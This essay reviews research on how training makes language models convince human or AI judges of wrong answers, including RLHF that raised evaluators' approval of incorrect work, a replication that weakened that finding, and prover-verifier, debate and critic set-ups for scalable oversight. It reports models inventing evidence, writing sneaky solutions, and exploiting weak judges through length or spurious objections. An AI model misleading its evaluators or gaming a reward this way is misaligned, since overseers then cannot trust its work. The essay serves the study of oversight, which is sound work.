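*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed early on that training can make wrong answers more convincing to real people. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, and an average of 34 tests per problem determined whether the program worked.

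The rewards were designed to approximate human judgment, including its shortcuts. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare replies from two models. In a pilot study for the programming task, people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This crude reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

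People then evaluated work from the original and trained models without knowing which was which. For the reading task, 35 people had three minutes per question and could refer to the passage. For programming, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it. The arrows show the change from the original model to the trained one.

| | Reading, reward from similar arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
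|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong work that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, the evaluators ended up making more mistakes than they would have by tossing a coin. The last row covers only questions that both models got wrong, so a change in the share of wrong answers can't explain that row's result.

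On the reading task, the trained model got better at inventing or selecting supporting evidence. It also stuck to one conclusion, whereas the original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. A judge of good arguments should reward consistency and evidence, which is why they were effective in defending a wrong answer.

A model can learn to convince people without learning to be elegant. The trained model's wrong programs were clumsier than before, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. In one example, the original model's program passed 58% of the benchmark's tests, and its clear structure let evaluators see the mistake. The trained model's program passed only 33%, but evaluators couldn't follow it, so they wrote three tests of their own, and it passed all three. The reward for code ignored style, so it did not favor readable programs.

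Wen and colleagues also trained models with an accurate reward, given only for a correct answer or a program that passed every test. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The share of wrong work that people approved grew much less than under the imitation rewards. On the reading task, the model's explanations were often unconvincing even when its answers were right, because the reward didn't depend on the explanations.

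### A failed replication

The reading result now looks much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models scored arguments without access to the passage. The model being trained was given only the start of each passage. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of these extracts as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The model being trained could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't identify it.

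Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model. With the original set-up, the reward again rose while accuracy fell somewhat. They then gave both models the full passage, used a newer base model and had it reason before answering, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

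The researchers tested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human evaluations. They also found that about a third of the programming problems had been cut short and that a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but they didn't run a corrected version of that task.

Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was deliberate, because people in a hurry can't check a long text either. That is a reasonable defence of hiding the passage from the judge, but a weaker one of hiding most of it from the model, since a model that can't find the right answer has little to learn except how to persuade. The original experiment is still evidence of what happens when neither the writer nor the judge can check the facts, but it doesn't establish that ordinary RLHF has this effect.

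*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF increased the share of responses with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. It also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). On a test of political neutrality, these increases ranged from about 4% to 10%. This is consistent with the failed replication, because a model could give more correct answers and also use more misleading language.

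### Rewarding work that a weaker checker can verify

If readers struggle to check a model's solutions, developers can reward the model for making them easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this on school mathematics problems with known answers. They call a solution legible if it is clear and easy to check.

They first rewarded only correct answers. The model became very accurate, but it started solving each problem in several ways, and later its solutions became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. Training with an accurate reward can therefore make solutions harder to read, much as it left the explanations unconvincing in Wen and colleagues' study.

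Kirchner and colleagues then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier:

1. The verifier learns to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, using the known answers.
2. The prover learns to play two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that do so.
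3. A fresh copy of the verifier trains on a mixture that includes the latest solutions from both roles, and the cycle repeats.

Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became more accurate. People also judged those solutions more accurately and quickly in later rounds, although only the small verifier had taken part in training. By the end, the solutions were as legible as at the start. The sneaky solutions seemed to become harder for people to catch, but the evidence comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

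Training for legibility reduced accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracy of Kirchner and colleagues' helpful prover at 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only on correctness. Accuracy similarly falls when users ask models for shorter proofs.

Kim and Lee avoided the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A solver is trained only to get the right answer, and a translator rewrites its solution to make it easier to check, while keeping the answer. On a similar set of problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%. In their version of the original game, the prover was right only 22.3% of the time, though they note that it couldn't reason before writing, which may also have lowered its accuracy.

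The translated solutions generally became shorter and more structured during training, which many readers would consider more elegant. But the translator also rewrites the solver's wrong answers, which made up 43% of the total, so the tidier presentation is safe only if the checker can still reject them. The verifier became harder to fool between the first and second rounds, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people could tell the correct translations from the incorrect ones.

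The method also depends on how much weaker the verifier is than the prover. Kirchner and colleagues got good results when the verifier's initial training used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. With a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and produced weak provers. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. The researchers suspect that a very small verifier can't check the work at all, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They say poor training settings could also explain these failures.

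### Adding an opponent

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two models argue for different answers, and a person or weaker model decides between them. The researchers hoped that refuting a false claim would be easier than defending it.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about short stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time. The table shows how often the judges chose the right answer.

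| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive without training them. A model wrote up to 16 versions of an argument, and another model picked the one most likely to win the judge's approval. This is the same kind of selection as picking the most elegant of many drafts. More persuasive debaters led the judge to more correct answers, while more persuasive consultants, who had no opponent, led it to fewer. Selection helped the side with the right answer more in debates but the side with the wrong answer more in consultancy, perhaps because the models were already good at defending the truth and had more room to improve at misleading.

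The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Khan and colleagues think this was essential, since otherwise a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right. They also warn that RLHF had already made their models fairly honest, so the result may not apply to a model that deceives people deliberately.

Training had a similar but smaller effect. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama model to debate, rewarding it according to the judge's final confidence in its side. This raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, even though the reward did not depend on the correct answers. Training consultants to persuade the same judge did not improve its accuracy. Much of debate's advantage came from showing the judge both sides. When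 the judge read speeches from two opposing consultants, most of the accuracy gap between debate and consultancy closed, although neither consultant had replied to the other.

### Debate as a reward for mathematics

In those experiments, the judge did not have the story. A more realistic problem is a judge that has all the information but is worse at the task than the model it judges. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (RLAIF is like RLHF, but the feedback comes from an AI model). They used a small version of Google's Gemini 2.5 to judge mathematical solutions from a larger one. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself.

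When the larger model trained against this judge alone, its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then declined as it found mistakes that the judge would accept. Kenton and colleagues had the same model also play a critic, who argued that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If it voted to accept the solution six times, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

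With the critic, the judge's accuracy stayed roughly steady for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the correct answer directly. The two-point gain is modest. It matters more that accuracy held up as training continued, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop.

The critic could also win by exploiting the judge. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limits also keep the critic from explaining complicated errors. They cite concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which debate training made solutions more accurate, but the critic learned to persuade the judge with spurious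 objections.

### Which judges benefit from debate

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. They recorded human judges' answers before and after each debate, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Listening to one consultant left accuracy roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

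This is encouraging because the debaters had no tool for verifying quotations, but 57.6% is not far above chance for a choice between two claims. The debate group also started lower and had more room to improve. When Carro and colleagues asked about a related claim that the debaters hadn't discussed, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant. People may therefore have learned which claim was true without correcting the belief behind their mistake.

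Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. When several copies of one model discussed their verdicts, a minority with the right answer switched sides more often than a minority with the wrong one, even when the correct minority had been more confident. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern, so developers who use many copies of a single judge may get little protection against errors from the extra copies.

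Supervision is likely to become harder as the gap in ability between the supervisor and the supervised model widens. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues that compared four methods of oversight. For the same gap in ability, debate succeeded more often than the other three methods, but all four succeeded less often as the supervised model became stronger.

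Another problem for judges of argument quality is that the better-looking argument may not be the more persuasive one. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models persuaded judges most when defending the position they already favoured, but could write more elaborate and higher-quality arguments for the opposite position. If a model's initial position is more often right than wrong, a reward for quality could favour the wrong side in cases where a reward for winning the debate would not.

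### Persuasion and polish outside the laboratory

Most conversations with an AI model have no opponent, so they resemble consultancy more than debate. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 19 models try to change nearly 77,000 people's opinions on political issues. They measured how far people's views moved and checked whether the models' claims were accurate.

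Training models for persuasion made them up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting them for it made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both methods worked largely by getting the models to supply more information. Where they made a model more persuasive, they also tended to make its claims less accurate. The false claims may not be what persuaded people, since a model pushed to produce many facts may run out of relevant true ones. Either way, the people in these conversations could not treat a lot of detail as a sign that the model was right.

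*Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) found that a sign of quality in scientific papers reversed when a language model seemed to have helped write them. Among preprints that seemed to have been written without a model's help, those in more complex language were more likely to appear later in a journal or conference, but among preprints that seemed to have been written with that help, they were less likely to.

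The relationship in the invented example reverses in the same way when 90% of wrong drafts look elegant. Sophisticated prose used to take skill and effort, which may be why it was more common in better research. Once a model could produce it in seconds, weak papers could have it too. But for the relationship to reverse, and not just disappear, sophisticated prose must have become more common in weak papers than in strong ones. Publication is also an imperfect measure of correctness, and complex language isn't the same as elegance, since a mathematician might well find the plainer paper more elegant.

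### Which rewards favour correct work

Pressure to convince a judge raised accuracy in some of these experiments and lowered it in others. The result seems to have depended mostly on what the judge could check. Chandna and colleagues' reward model had the full text of the story, and Khan and colleagues' judges had genuine quotations. Wen and colleagues' reward models had only the argument, so they could reward little except how convincing it sounded.

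It also matters whether the judge learns from its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solutions were correct. In each round, they trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct, then used the known answers to train a new verifier on the solutions that had fooled the old one. The prover generally took longer to find an exploit in later rounds, and eventually it failed to find one in some of the larger verifiers during a full training run. Kenton and colleagues never updated their judge, and without a critic the solver soon learned to exploit it.

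Rewarding elegance only when the answer is correct can still fail. Kirchner and colleagues tested a similar rule, under which the helpful prover earned credit for a convincing solution only if it was correct. Training went less well than under their main reward. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly adopted different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without learning to find errors. A judge of elegance could also come to rely on style instead of finding errors if correct and incorrect proofs in its training data differed in style.

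None of these experiments used elegance ratings as the reward and then measured correctness. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes plans for a similar experiment, but there is no answer key, so correctness would be hard to measure.

Competition mathematics would be a better place to start, because researchers can check the proofs. They could train three copies of one model on the same problems, rewarding one only for elegance, one only for correctness, and one for elegance only when the proof is correct. They would then need to measure how many proofs were correct, and how often correct and incorrect proofs looked elegant to judges not used in the training.

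Those two measurements could give different results. Suppose the combined reward raised the share of correct drafts from 30% to 60%, but also made 95% of drafts look elegant, whether they were correct or not. A reader would get more correct drafts, but elegance would no longer help to identify them.
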